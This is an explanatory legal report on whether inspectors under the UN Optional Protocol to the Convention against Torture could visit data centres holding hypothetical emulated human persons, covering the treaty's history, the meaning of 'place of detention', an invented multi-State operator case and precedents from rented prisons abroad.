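# Inspecting Servers as Places of Detention: The Optional Protocol to the Convention Against Torture and Emulated Persons

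## The inspection system and what an emulated person would be

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT) is a United Nations treaty under which independent inspectors visit prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and other places that people may not leave at will. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2002, and it has been in force since 2006. Its parent treaty, the Convention against Torture of 1984, forbids torture and obliges States to prevent it. The Optional Protocol adds a practical method of prevention, in which the inspectors look around, talk with detainees in private and tell the government what should change.

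An emulated person, still hypothetical, is a mind that a computer would produce by simulating a particular human brain so closely that memory, character and the capacity to suffer carried over. If such persons ever exist, they will live on servers that somebody else controls. Could inspectors enter a data centre under the Optional Protocol as they enter a prison? Which State would have to let them in, and what could they find out once inside? No UN body appears to have taken up these questions, and no published paper seems to apply the treaty to emulated persons. Most of the answers must therefore be inferred from the treaty's text, the practice of prison inspectors and research on how an outsider can verify what a computer is doing.

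### Visiting before anyone complains

Human rights bodies mostly act after abuse has happened. The Committee against Torture, the experts who supervise the 1984 Convention, may send a mission to a country only on well-founded allegations of systematic torture, and only with the government's consent. The standard manual on the newer treaty, the Association for the Prevention of Torture and Inter-American Institute of Human Rights' *Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture* (2010), stresses the contrast. A State that ratifies the Optional Protocol consents in advance to regular and unannounced visits, which can take place without any allegation.

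The case for inspecting places of detention is that they are closed to the outside world and the people in them depend on those in charge for their most basic needs. Abuse can result from policy, but also from neglect, poor training or lack of money, and without outside visitors it can go unchallenged. Quinto (2026), in *Twenty Years of OPCAT*, describes the expectation that regular scrutiny, dialogue and openness make ill-treatment less likely. The manual adds that the possibility of an unannounced visit deters abuse, though it bases this on the experience of earlier visiting bodies and offers no measurements.

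Under the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (Centre for International Law, 2002), the UN's visiting body makes recommendations rather than handing down verdicts. It communicates them "confidentially to the State Party", which undertakes to examine them and discuss how to carry them out. The report stays confidential unless the State asks for publication or publishes part of it. If the State refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the Committee against Torture may go public. The drafters gave up publicity to gain access, since a government has less reason to refuse inspectors if it does not expect to be judged in public.

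### From Red Cross visits to a treaty

The model for the inspection system was the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose delegates visited prisoners of war and political prisoners. Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker and philanthropist, studied the existing methods against torture and concluded that these visits were extremely effective. He wanted such visits in every place of detention in the world, and in 1977 he founded the Swiss Committee against Torture (today the Association for the Prevention of Torture) to campaign for them.

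Negotiations on the Convention against Torture began the next year, and the campaigners first hoped to include a visiting body in it. They gave this up because many States would have resisted unrestricted inspection of their prisons, and the dispute could have prevented the whole Convention from being adopted. Niall McDermot of the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of lawyers, persuaded Gautier to seek a separate, optional treaty. Costa Rica submitted a draft in March 1980 and asked the UN to set it aside until the Convention was finished.

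In 1987, before the Optional Protocol existed, the Council of Europe adopted its own convention on the prevention of torture, which created a committee to visit places of detention in the member States that have ratified it. The committee made a record 22 country visits in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions* (2026). Its members went to 74 prisons and 69 police stations, but also to 17 mental health hospitals, 11 immigration detention centres and 10 social care homes. Preventive visits have thus long covered places other than prisons where people depend on a keeper, including care homes, where nobody lives as a punishment. Any argument for extending the visits to servers would have to build on that.

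A UN working group took up the idea again in 1992 and spent years planning a single international body, until the talks stalled. In 2001 Mexico, supported by other Latin American States, proposed that every State should also set up its own visiting body. The chair of the working group combined the two designs in a compromise text, which the General Assembly adopted on 18 December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. The United States, Nigeria, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted against it. (Nigeria has since joined, and in 2025 it was among the countries with a new national visiting body.) The treaty entered into force on 22 June 2006, after the twentieth ratification.

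### Two levels of inspectors

The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture operates at the international level. It has 25 members, whom the States parties elect by secret ballot for four-year terms, renewable once, according to the GQUAL Campaign's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026). In the latest vote, on 1 October 2026, 22 candidates competed for 13 seats, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine for first time has rep on UN Subcommittee* (2026). The treaty requires members to have professional experience in the administration of justice, particularly in criminal law or in prison or police administration, or in other fields relevant to the treatment of detainees. The treaty does not name computing among these fields, but members may bring outside experts from a roster, and Quinto argues that monitoring teams should now include people who know digital technologies. He is referring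 to the software that prisons use to score and watch human inmates, not to emulated persons in detention.

Each State party must set up one or more national preventive mechanisms within a year of joining, and must maintain them. States can choose the form these take. Some have created new bodies, and others have given the task to an existing human rights commission or ombudsman. The State must guarantee the mechanisms independence, qualified staff and the necessary resources. Besides visiting places of detention, the mechanisms make recommendations to the authorities and may comment on existing and draft laws.

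Most inspection happens at the national level, because the Subcommittee cannot visit often. According to the record of a United Nations meeting of the States parties, it makes 8 to 10 country visits a year, which would bring it to each State once in ten years. In 2025 a shortage of funds cut the number to four. On those four trips its members visited more than 100 places of detention and interviewed more than 900 people, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026).

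The powers of the two levels are nearly the same. Articles 14 and 20 list what States undertake to grant.

| Power | Subcommittee (article 14) | National preventive mechanism (article 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Unrestricted access to the number of detainees, the number and location of places, and all information on treatment and conditions | Access to the same information |
| Access | Unrestricted access to all places of detention, their installations and facilities | Access to the same places, installations and facilities |
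| Private interviews | With detainees, without witnesses, and with anyone else who may have relevant information | The same |
| Free choice | Of the places to visit and the persons to interview | The same |

The word "unrestricted" appears only in article 14. It is hard to say how much its absence from article 20 matters, since access to "all" information and "all" places is already very wide. For a data centre, the phrase "installations and facilities" may matter more, because it could give inspectors access to the equipment that runs the place as well as the room where a detainee is held. This reading is an inference, since the drafters were thinking of buildings.

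These powers bind only States that have joined the Protocol. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (2025) counted 94 States parties at the end of 2024. Bangladesh and Colombia then ratified, and a UN press release of 24 November 2025 put the total at 96 (Scoop, *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*, 2025). The total may have risen since, as the Subcommittee's vice-chair said in April 2026 that the Subcommittee had been in contact with Thailand, Timor-Leste and Tajikistan about ratifying.

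### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The proposed technique for making an emulated person is whole brain emulation. Researchers first cut preserved brain tissue into very thin slices and image them finely enough to show single nerve cells and the synapses, or junctions, between them. From the images they trace a wiring diagram, called a connectome. They then build a model, a program that represents each cell, each connection and the rules by which one cell affects another. The wiring alone does not determine those rules, so the modellers have to measure or estimate how strongly each connection acts. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating the state of the whole network moment by moment and providing it with simulated senses and a simulated body.

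*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) defines such an emulation as a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of the brain "to a selected level of detail". Nobody yet knows what level would be enough to preserve a person.

No human emulation exists. The philosophers Bradley and Saad think a fine-grained one may be decades away, if it is possible at all, and the results they collect, which run to 2024, support that view. In 2020, Google researchers and collaborators mapped about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections in the central brain of a fruit fly. By 2024, after years of failed attempts, researchers had begun to simulate the whole nervous system of the nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons, but imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours. Size is less of an obstacle than accuracy. In 2021, a team used a supercomputer to run a human-scale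 model of the cerebellum, with some 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion connections. The model was generic, not a copy of a particular person's cerebellum, and it ran 600 times more slowly than the activity it modelled.

Progress could speed up, and Bradley and Saad give the automation of imaging and tracing as one reason. But the emulated persons considered here would be harder to create than the one they mainly discuss. Their imagined emulation, Emma, blends brain scans from thousands of volunteers. In their story, transferring one individual's mind to a computer would still take a large technological leap.

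### Why such a person would be easy to abuse

Emma's story shows what control over a running mind would allow. A company called OpenMind builds her, tests her and rents her out. Its engineers can harm her without being cruel, using only the ordinary tools of software development.

For some tasks, OpenMind makes copies of her that each exist just long enough to solve one piece of a problem and report the answer. If each copy is a person, the company has created and ended many lives during routine work.

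They also stop her and return her to earlier states. OpenMind finds that Emma does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, so it repeatedly restores conditions of that kind. The same operation would erase evidence of abuse. A prisoner beaten by guards has bruises and a memory of the beating, but an emulated person restored to her state of the day before would have neither, and could sincerely tell an inspector that nothing had happened. An operator could also simply pause her, which would prevent her from complaining at all.

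The engineers go further by editing Emma. They induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops thinking it, and they give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad remark that the company would make sure she said how happy she was to be working if anyone asked. Preventive visits rely heavily on private interviews, but the company holding Emma could have shaped what she thinks and says.

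An emulated person could also be run very fast. OpenMind puts Emma through about 10 million years of subjective time in just under two years of clock time, so they could suffer many lifetimes of harm between one board meeting and the next.

Emma is a thought experiment, and Bradley and Saad say they do not mean her to predict how a typical emulation would fare. They also write about moral wrongs, including wrongful confinement, rather than the law of detention. The degree of her dependence still applies to detention. Human detainees rely on their keepers for food, medicine and contact with the outside, while an emulated person would rely on hers for each further second of experience and for the content of her memory.

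### The personhood assumption and a worked example

The argument below assumes that an emulated human is a "person" within the meaning of the Optional Protocol, which is disputed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle and judged brain simulations the most likely kind to support it. The sample probably overrepresents people who find the idea plausible. Even if everyone agreed that an emulation has experiences, that would not settle whether a treaty written for human beings covers it.

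This report uses one invented case throughout. A company registered in State B, with its staff in State C, rents part of a commercial data centre in State A. The company is the operator because it controls the software that runs the emulated persons. The owner of the building and machines is the host, which may know little about what the company does with them.

The company holds 50 emulated persons on the rented machines, copied from five donors, the people whose brains it scanned. Thirty are instances, meaning running copies. The other 20 are snapshots, meaning stored states that the company could restart at any time.

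The instances run at a speed ratio of 100, so each lives through 100 hours for every hour on the clock. An hour is about four days to them, and a five-day working week is well over a year. If inspectors visited State A once in ten years, an instance that ran without a break would live a thousand years between visits. A snapshot would live through none of that time, and when restarted it would resume from the moment the company stopped it.

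## Whether running on a server can be deprivation of liberty

In the invented case, inspectors have a right to enter the data centre in State A only if it is a place of detention under article 4 of the Optional Protocol. In the Centre for International Law's copy of the text, paragraph 1 obliges each State to allow visits wherever persons "are or may be deprived of their liberty", whether by order of a public authority, at its instigation, or with its consent or acquiescence. Paragraph 2 defines deprivation of liberty as detention, imprisonment or placement in a "public or private custodial setting" which the person is "not permitted to leave at will", and ends with the words "by order of any judicial, administrative or other authority".

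If those closing words mean that a place of detention needs an official order, they could exclude the machines in State A, because no judge or ministry ordered the company to keep anyone on its servers. The main guide on this point is the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol* (2024). (A general comment is a treaty body's published explanation of how it understands its treaty.) The Subcommittee insists that the two paragraphs complement each other and should be read together. On that reading, a confinement that the State merely tolerates can count, even if no official ordered it. Whether State A tolerates this one depends on what its authorities know and do.

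A lawyer might also make the weaker argument that the company is itself an "other authority", since the word "public" does not appear in that part of paragraph 2. After "judicial" and "administrative", the phrase more naturally means people who hold some official power. The Australian National Preventive Mechanism (2023), the group of bodies that inspect places of detention in Australia, gave a doctor, a psychiatrist and a police officer as possible examples when it commented on the draft.

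### Where an emulated person is

For the Subcommittee, the deciding factor is whether people are free to leave at will, whatever the place is called and however national law classifies it. It therefore matters little that a commercial data centre has no cells or guards. The Subcommittee's examples include nursing homes, orphanages, aeroplanes, quarantine hotels and rented housing for people with intellectual disabilities whose service provider restricts them. A street can also qualify while police encircle demonstrators on it. The place may be temporary, private and run for profit.

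It is less obvious where an emulated person is. She might experience a flat by the sea while processors in State A produce the experience. For article 4, the location of the processors seems to be enough to place her. They are in a building with an address, and whoever controls them can hurt her, stop her or let her go. Inspectors would not have to treat the simulated flat as a place in law, although they would want to know what happens in it.

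The obvious objection is that the drafters had bodies and buildings in mind. The treaty's references to prison administration and to installations support this, as does practice. The UN's *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025) lists visits to more than 170 places in 2024, including 58 prisons, 69 police stations and 15 psychiatric and healthcare institutions. People were physically present in all of them. A government could add that treaty terms take their ordinary meaning, and that leaving a place ordinarily means physically exiting it.

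The Subcommittee answers arguments of this kind by appealing to the Optional Protocol's purpose. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms to be read in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, which here is to prevent torture through visits to all places of deprivation of liberty. The Subcommittee therefore describes the concept of such a place as one that "evolves with time" and can take in new situations. This gives the case for servers some support. But the concept has grown from prisons to care homes and police cordons, and in each of the Subcommittee's examples somebody is physically present. Extending it to people without bodies would be a larger step than any the Subcommittee has taken. The best argument for taking it is that article 4 uses the word "persons" and does not require them to have bodies. If an emulated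 human counts as a person, it would be odd to deny her protection because she has no body.

One paragraph of the comment, paragraph 54, deals with digital technology. The Subcommittee first recalls the technologies that people had to use in compulsory quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic, which in some instances led to deprivation of liberty. It then observes that digital, non-physical environments can now be used for treatment that the Convention against Torture prohibits. It does not say that a digital space can be a place of detention, or mention digital persons. *Detained or Not Detained*, a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reads the paragraph as hinting that digital spaces may themselves deprive people of liberty, which goes beyond the wording. The paragraph supports the narrower point that ill-treatment can take place in an environment with no physical existence,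 and the Subcommittee was presumably thinking of human users.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines detention as confining someone in a "narrowly bounded place", which seems less helpful to an emulated person. An operator could give its instances a simulated continent to roam and deny that they are narrowly bounded. One reply is that the Red Cross uses this definition to guide its own work, and it is not part of the Optional Protocol. The Subcommittee quotes it only as one of several broad approaches consistent with its own. Another reply is that the processors are narrowly bounded, however large the simulated landscape.

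The size of the landscape could still matter somewhat. The Australian National Preventive Mechanism points to case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which distinguishes deprivation of liberty from a mere restriction on movement. The difference is one of degree, and the court considers together the size of the area, the possibility of leaving it, the amount of supervision and the person's isolation from social contact. If an instance has a simulated continent, the size of the area points away from deprivation of liberty. But if the operator can observe everything she does, choose whom she meets and keep her from going anywhere else, the other factors all point towards it.

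### Custody and placement

A "custodial setting" implies that somebody has charge of the person in it. The Committee against Torture uses the phrase "custody or control" and applies it to hospitals, schools and institutions that care for children or older people. The company clearly has such control, since it determines what its instances perceive and whether they exist from one moment to the next. The host less clearly has custody or control, since it may know little about its customer's business. But article 4 concerns the setting, which is the same room of machines whether one firm runs it or two. The Subcommittee applies the treaty to private institutions and to those that outsource their work, so splitting the business between an operator and a host should not take the machines outside the treaty.

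Starting an instance on a particular machine is "placement" in a fairly ordinary sense, because the company chose the machine. This is true even if she first woke up in State A and was never brought there from somewhere else. A child born inside a closed institution never entered it either, but someone is still keeping her there.

The Subcommittee's position is that people in places of detention may have entered voluntarily, as patients and residents of care homes often do. Deprivation of liberty depends on whether they can leave when they change their minds. The company might reply that all five donors agreed to the scan knowing what would follow, and each instance may even remember signing the form. But a donor's advance consent cannot settle the question for an instance who has since lived for years and wants to leave.

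### Persons who may be there

Article 4 covers places where persons "are or may be" deprived of liberty. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture takes this to include places where people "currently are, previously were or potentially may be" held, and leaves the judgement to the inspectors, so they would not have to prove that somebody was running on a machine before asking to see it. This matters more for servers than for prisons, because a rack running emulated persons could look like any other rack.

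Without any limit, however, "may be" would cover every sufficiently powerful data centre in the world. The Subcommittee sets no threshold of suspicion. In practice, inspectors would have to choose sites according to risk, which the Australian National Preventive Mechanism thinks should determine how often monitors visit places of detention in general. They would visit an operator known to have scanned donors before a company that rents out storage for photographs.

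The Subcommittee says a place can qualify as a place of detention however briefly people are confined there. This would cover copies that an operator makes for a single task and then deletes. At a speed ratio of 100, a copy that ran for six minutes would live through ten hours.

### What leaving would mean

The treaty's words are "not permitted to leave", which might suggest that an operator could avoid inspection by giving permission. In 2023 the Australian monitors asked the Subcommittee whether its test was permission to leave or ability to leave. They cited *Tarak and Depe v. Turkey*, in which an eight-year-old boy had been alone in a police station. The European Court thought it unnecessary to establish whether the premises were closed and guarded, since nobody could have expected a child that young to leave by himself. The monitors also pointed out that taking away someone's wheelchair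 restrains them.

In its final comment, the Subcommittee considers both whether people are permitted to leave a place and whether they are able to. A person may have a theoretical right to leave but be unable to use it for "physical, medical, economic or other reasons". A place is also one of deprivation of liberty if the ability to leave it is "somehow limited", or if leaving would expose the person to serious human rights violations. The Subcommittee goes further for people with disabilities. Many stay in institutions, or even in family homes, because they cannot get the support to live elsewhere. Without that support, the place should count as one of deprivation of liberty even though no order confines them.

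Much of this fits an emulated person closely. Telling her that she is free to go means little if she has no network connection, no money and no other server to run on. Her situation resembles that of the boy in the police station, and cutting off her only connection is like taking away a disabled person's wheelchair. The disability argument does not transfer automatically, because it rests partly on a separate UN treaty that recognises a right to live independently with support, and no treaty recognises a right to computing power. The idea that lack of help can confine a person as effectively as a lock still applies, but only by analogy.

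For an emulated person, the closest equivalent to walking out is moving to a different host, under an operator of her choice. The current operator would pause her, save her state and send it to the new operator, who would start her again on its own machines. The current operator would then have to delete its copy, because if it kept the copy and ran it, a second person with the same memories up to the pause would still be inside.

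Free communication is another candidate. An instance might work for outside employers, talk to friends or even steer a robot through a city while still running in State A. Under the European Court's factors, this would make her situation less like detention, because she would be less isolated and less supervised. It would not be enough if the operator could cut the connection at will, just as having a telephone does not end a prisoner's detention. But she would need communication for any other exit, because without it she could not find a new host, compare terms or ask a lawyer for help.

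An operator might also offer to pause or permanently end an instance who no longer wished to stay. A pause stops her experience, but the operator keeps her entire state and can restart her on terms she can no longer influence. Ending her would put her beyond the operator's reach, and there may be good reasons to give her that choice. But a prison that let its inmates die on request would still not be a place they could leave at will, and the same should hold for a server.

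### If every emulation needs a host, is every host a jail?

A human being can leave a building and stand in the street, but an emulated person must always be running on somebody's machine. If needing a host amounts to detention, then every host is a place of detention however well she is treated there, and the term no longer separates good conditions from bad.

The natural reply is that everybody has to be somewhere. A tenant may have to live in a rented flat all her life, but she is not her landlord's prisoner if she can give notice and move to another. A convict whom the authorities transfer from one prison to another remains a convict. The difference lies in who decides on the move. By this reasoning a usable right to transfer would separate hosting from detention. The treaty contains no such test, but one can be built from what the Subcommittee has written about leaving in practice. It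 would ask at least the following:

- **Asking.** Can she request a transfer, and talk to possible new hosts, without the operator blocking the message or punishing her for it?
- **Somewhere to go.** Is there another operator that is willing to take her, can run her and will not abuse her?
- **Cost.** Can she pay for the move, or will somebody else?
- **Time.** Does the move happen quickly by her own clock? At a speed ratio of 100, a notice period of 30 days would last her more than eight years.
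- **Completeness.** Does she leave with her memories intact, and does the old operator delete what remains?

An operator could fail this test while sincerely believing that its instances are free. For example, it might protect trade secrets by letting an instance leave only after erasing everything she learned while working for clients. After years of such work, she would have to give up much of her life to leave. That seems to limit her ability to leave in the Subcommittee's sense, though the Subcommittee has never considered a similar case.

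The answer to the second question in the list can also depend on the whole market. A traveller in an airport transit zone may be free to fly to any country that admits her, but that freedom is useless if no country will. The European Court has found that confinement in such zones was a deprivation of liberty in some cases. Similarly, if a handful of operators all offered emulated persons the same bad terms, a right to move between them would add little to those persons' liberty.

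The test assumes that an instance who can leave "at will" has a will of her own, but an operator could edit her until she no longer wanted to go. She would still have every right on the list but would never use any of them. Human detention shares this problem only in part. The Australian National Preventive Mechanism counts psychotropic medication used to manage behaviour in aged care among the restraints that can affect someone's ability to leave. By analogy, an edit that removed the wish to leave would be a restraint, and the instance could not use her right to transfer. Detecting such an edit is far harder than reading the operator's terms of service.

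The Subcommittee's wording may also be too broad. A hospital patient who depends on a ventilator cannot leave for medical reasons, so on a literal reading an exemplary intensive care ward would be a place of deprivation of liberty. So, presumably, would every well-run server that hosts an emulated person. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the label does not imply wrongdoing. It means that inspectors may visit, as they already visit hospitals and nursing homes that have done nothing wrong. The burden falls mainly on the inspectors. EJIL: Talk! raised the question of how national bodies will handle such a vast mandate when many human rights institutions are losing funds, and it did so before anybody proposed adding servers.

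The transfer test therefore works better as something for inspectors to apply during a visit than as a condition for letting them in. Inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a right to leave is real, and the words "may be" in article 4 allow them to visit and check. In the invented case, suppose the company's terms give the 30 instances no right to move and no contact with anyone but clients. The instances would be in a custodial setting they cannot leave, and on the Subcommittee's approach the argument for treating the machines as a place of detention would be strong. If the company let them leave promptly on request, the argument would be weak, even though they would still need some machine to run on.

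### Whether a snapshot is held

The company's 20 snapshots experience nothing, want nothing and cannot ask to leave. That alone does not rule out detention, because a patient under anaesthetic in a locked ward also wants nothing for the moment, and few people would say that she is out of custody until she wakes. Much depends on whether a snapshot is a person at rest or only the information from which a person could be made. If it is only information, storing it may no more detain someone than an archive detains the people who wrote its letters. Assuming that an emulated human is a person while running does not settle which of these a snapshot is.

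How an instance came to be stored may also matter. One could ask to be paused for ten years, with reliable instructions for restarting her, much as a patient consents to an operation. Another might ask for a transfer and be paused instead, and it is hard to describe this without saying that the operator is keeping her.

Inspectors often do not need to settle this question to have a right to visit. Article 4 applies to places where persons may be deprived of liberty, and the company could start any of its snapshots on the same machines within moments. The Subcommittee also includes places where people "previously were" held. A server full of paused people should be open to inspection, as an empty cell block is. Otherwise, an operator could avoid a visit by pausing every instance when the inspectors arrived and truthfully reporting that nobody was running.

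A vault that stores snapshots on tape, with no equipment capable of running them, is a more doubtful case, because nobody could wake there until the data was moved elsewhere. If a snapshot is a person, the vault holds people who cannot leave. If it is not, the vault holds nobody and, unlike an empty prison, is not equipped to, so calling it a place where persons may be detained stretches the phrase considerably. Neither the treaty nor the comment resolves this. The answer also affects how many people an operator must declare, a problem inspectors face once they are inside.

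### How far the Subcommittee's reading binds States

Much of the argument so far relies on the general comment, which the Subcommittee calls "authoritative guidance" but which is not part of the treaty. Article 11, which sets out the Subcommittee's tasks, does not expressly empower it to issue interpretations, and no article obliges States to accept them. Lawyers commonly treat such documents as important but not binding. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) deal separately with the pronouncements of expert treaty bodies. A United Nations document on the Commission's work discusses those of human rights bodies under "subsidiary means", which help determine what the law is but do not create it.

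The comment deserves some respect. According to its annual report, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture began work on the comment in 2020 and consulted States parties, national monitors, academics and survivors of torture. The reaction was positive when the Subcommittee presented the finished text to the Committee against Torture in November 2024. However, consulting governments does not mean that they agreed. The Subcommittee relies heavily on its own earlier reports and guidelines to argue that the definition should be interpreted as extensively as possible, although it also shows that regional courts and other UN bodies take a broad view of detention.

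Several governments have resisted broad readings even for places far more familiar than a server. EJIL: Talk! reports that many States parties have tried to limit, by law or in practice, the types of facility that monitors may visit. Some national laws allow visits only where an administrative or judicial authority ordered the detention. This narrow reading would exclude the company in State A. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Draft General Comment on Article 4 of Optional Protocol* (2023) describes how the Australian Government has monitors prioritise "primary" places of detention instead of covering them all. The Committee against Torture concluded in 2022 that this approach left out several places and ran counter to article 4.

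Some of the resistance comes from habit. In December 2024, the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) held a workshop with two Chilean ministries to promote the broad definition. The obstacles raised there included "cultural resistance to change within institutions" and a lack of people and technology for monitoring. The participants were discussing places such as boarding schools and customs facilities. Officials who hesitate to recognise a boarding school as a possible place of detention would probably be more reluctant to recognise a server as one.

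Zyberi and Salama (2023) observe in *The Influence of Politics on the Work of the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies* that general comments developing States' legal obligations are among the most contentious things these bodies produce. A government that objected to visits to data centres could not opt out of those visits alone, because article 30 forbids reservations. It could refuse entry and argue about the meaning of article 4, and the Optional Protocol has no clause sending such a dispute to a court. It could also leave the treaty, with effect one year after giving notice. The Subcommittee would therefore have a reason for caution, because a State that withdrew over servers would also end its obligation to admit the Subcommittee to its prisons.

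### Changing the treaty

States could remove the doubt by amending the Optional Protocol under article 34. Any State party may send a proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it to the others and asks whether they want a conference. If at least one third of the 96 States parties (32) say yes within four months, the Secretary-General must call one. The conference adopts the amendment by two thirds of the States parties present and voting. The amendment comes into force once two thirds of all States parties (64) have accepted it under their own constitutional procedures, and it binds only those that have accepted it.

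An amendment could state that emulated persons are persons, that snapshots count, and what an operator must offer before its instances are considered free to leave. But adding emulated persons to the text would suggest that the old text did not cover them, and any government that declined the amendment could use this to keep inspectors out. Up to a third of the parties might remain under the old wording, with a better argument for refusing inspections than they had before.

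A State could open its data centres to inspectors before anyone settles whether running on a server can be deprivation of liberty. Nothing in the Optional Protocol stops it from adding data centres to the law that governs its national preventive mechanism, and article 19 allows the mechanism to propose the change. Some national laws already list the kinds of place that monitors may visit, and according to the Subcommittee, monitors have generally gone beyond those lists. However, the State's law would not protect an emulated person whose operator had moved her abroad.

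## Which State would have to admit the inspectors

If the operator moves its emulated persons abroad, a different State would have to admit the inspectors, or perhaps none would. Article 4 covers a place of detention only if it is under the State's "jurisdiction and control" and a public authority ordered, instigated, consented to or acquiesced in the confinement. In the hypothetical case, the company is registered in one country, its staff are in a second and its machines are in a third, and none of the three governments asked it to hold anybody.

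### From an official order to looking away

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture explains what each of the four links means in its general comment. The examples in the last column are inferences.

| Link | Meaning | Possible example on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A court or another State body decides on the confinement | A court freezes a bankrupt operator's assets and forbids anyone to move the instances |
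| Instigation | Officials encourage the confinement or otherwise aim to bring it about | A ministry subsidises emulated workers on condition that they cannot leave |
| Consent | The State expressly agrees to it | A regulator approves terms of service that give instances no way out |
| Acquiescence | The authorities know or should know of it and do nothing to prevent or end it | The regulator hears of such terms and takes no action |

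An ordinary data-centre licence would probably not amount to consent. It covers matters such as electricity, planning and fire safety, so the official who signs it has not agreed to the confinement of anyone inside. The licence is still evidence that State A has power over the site and some reason to know what happens there.

The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture also has a broader test, based on what it calls the State's "regulatory function". A place falls under the treaty if the State regulates the kind of situation in which people are confined there, or "might be expected to" regulate it. The Subcommittee had set out this test earlier, in advice annexed to its ninth annual report. It added there that national mechanisms should keep proportionality in mind when they set priorities, which would be useful advice for inspections in a country with many data centres.

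"Might be expected" can be read as a prediction or as a demand. Both readings cover care homes, because most States regulate them and most people think they should. For emulated persons, the two readings could give different answers. In the early years perhaps no State would have any rules on emulation, and a government could say that nobody expected it to act. But if the phrase is read as a demand, a State that has promised to prevent torture is expected to regulate any business that keeps people where they cannot leave.

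The Subcommittee's examples of private places support the demanding reading. It visited daaras, traditional Qur'anic schools, in Senegal because it considered that young children were or could be deprived of their liberty there with the State's tacit consent. It also counts clandestine clinics that claim to "treat" homosexuality as places of detention. Such clinics are unlicensed by definition, so a lack of regulation cannot be enough to take a place outside the treaty.

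These examples do not settle what happens when a State does not know about the detention. Neighbours can see that children live in a school, but State A might not know that anyone is living on the rented machines. It would find it hard to plead ignorance once the company had advertised emulated workers, a donor's family had complained or an instance had written to a newspaper. If it then did nothing, the case for acquiescence would be strong. Without such a warning, the case would have to rest on the State's general failure to ask what its data centres run. That case would be weaker, but it would get stronger once everyone knew that emulation was possible.

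If a State bans unlicensed emulation and enforces the ban, it has neither consented to nor acquiesced in a criminal's hidden server, any more than it acquiesces in a kidnapper's cellar. The police should enter the premises, and the Optional Protocol may add nothing. The Australian National Preventive Mechanism was concerned that, under the draft comment, governments could argue that unlawful or secret detention involves no "regulatory function" and so exclude the places where the risk of torture is highest. The final text partly addresses this concern by including places that a State allows to exist outside its authority, but it doesn't say how hard a State must look for them.

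### One word in two languages

The English text of article 4 covers places under a State's "jurisdiction and control", but the French text uses *ou* ("or") instead of "and". All six language versions of the treaty are equally authoritative, so a government cannot simply insist on the English one.

The Subcommittee reads "jurisdiction and control" as "jurisdiction or control". It argues that this reading best serves the purpose of preventing torture, and that requiring both would create unacceptable "grey areas", such as a region that rebels have taken from the government or a prison that one country runs inside another. A sceptical government could reply that the Subcommittee is choosing the reading that gives it the most places to visit, and that the narrower "and" is the only obligation every State clearly accepted. The Subcommittee seems to have the better argument, since under "and" two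 States could divide jurisdiction and control between them so that neither had to admit inspectors.

The choice of wording hardly matters for State A. The data centre is on its territory, its courts have power over the host, and its police can enter the building, so the place is under both its jurisdiction and its control. The wording matters more for States with an indirect connection to the machines.

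### Prisons that one country rents from another

Governments have already rented places of detention abroad. In 2010 Belgium, whose own prisons were overcrowded, began renting a fully staffed prison at Tilburg in the Netherlands. When the Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture visited in October 2011, the prison held about 650 prisoners, most of whom Belgium had transferred against their will. According to the committee's *Report to the Governments of Belgium and the Netherlands on the visit* (2012), the Netherlands provided the building and nearly all the staff, and Dutch criminal law applied inside. Belgian courts had imposed the sentences, and the prison regime, the director and two deputies were Belgian.

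The committee found "clearly shared jurisdiction". It notified both governments of the visit, sent both the report and expected each to answer for its own part. This is a sensible model for a data centre that involves several States. It is not a direct precedent, because the committee works under a European convention that refers only to "jurisdiction", so it did not have to decide whether a State must have both jurisdiction and control or only one of them.

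When Norway planned to rent another Dutch prison, Norgerhaven, its national mechanism asked the UN Subcommittee for guidance. The Subcommittee adopted an opinion in February 2015, which Norway's Parliamentary Ombudsman published in *The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) has issued an opinion* (2015). Under the opinion, the State that sends the prisoners should make sure its mechanism can visit them, in law and in practice. The receiving State's mechanism should also be able to visit, and each mechanism should be able to take its recommendations to both governments. Where the two mechanisms have different standards, the higher one applies.

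The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (2016) found that the Dutch mechanism did not monitor the prisons rented to Belgium and Norway, and recommended that the Netherlands give it the capacity to do so. The Government of the Netherlands rejected this in its *Replies of the Netherlands* (2016), where it quoted the English words "jurisdiction and control" and asserted that they did not cover the rented prisons. It argued that the prison sentences, the applicable law and the governors were all foreign, so the Dutch mechanism was not competent to advise either country. Norway could send its own mechanism, but Belgium had not ratified the Optional Protocol and had none. No national mechanism therefore had a mandate to visit the Belgian prisoners at Tilburg, even though they were held in a State that had joined the treaty. The European committee had visited Tilburg, but under its own convention.

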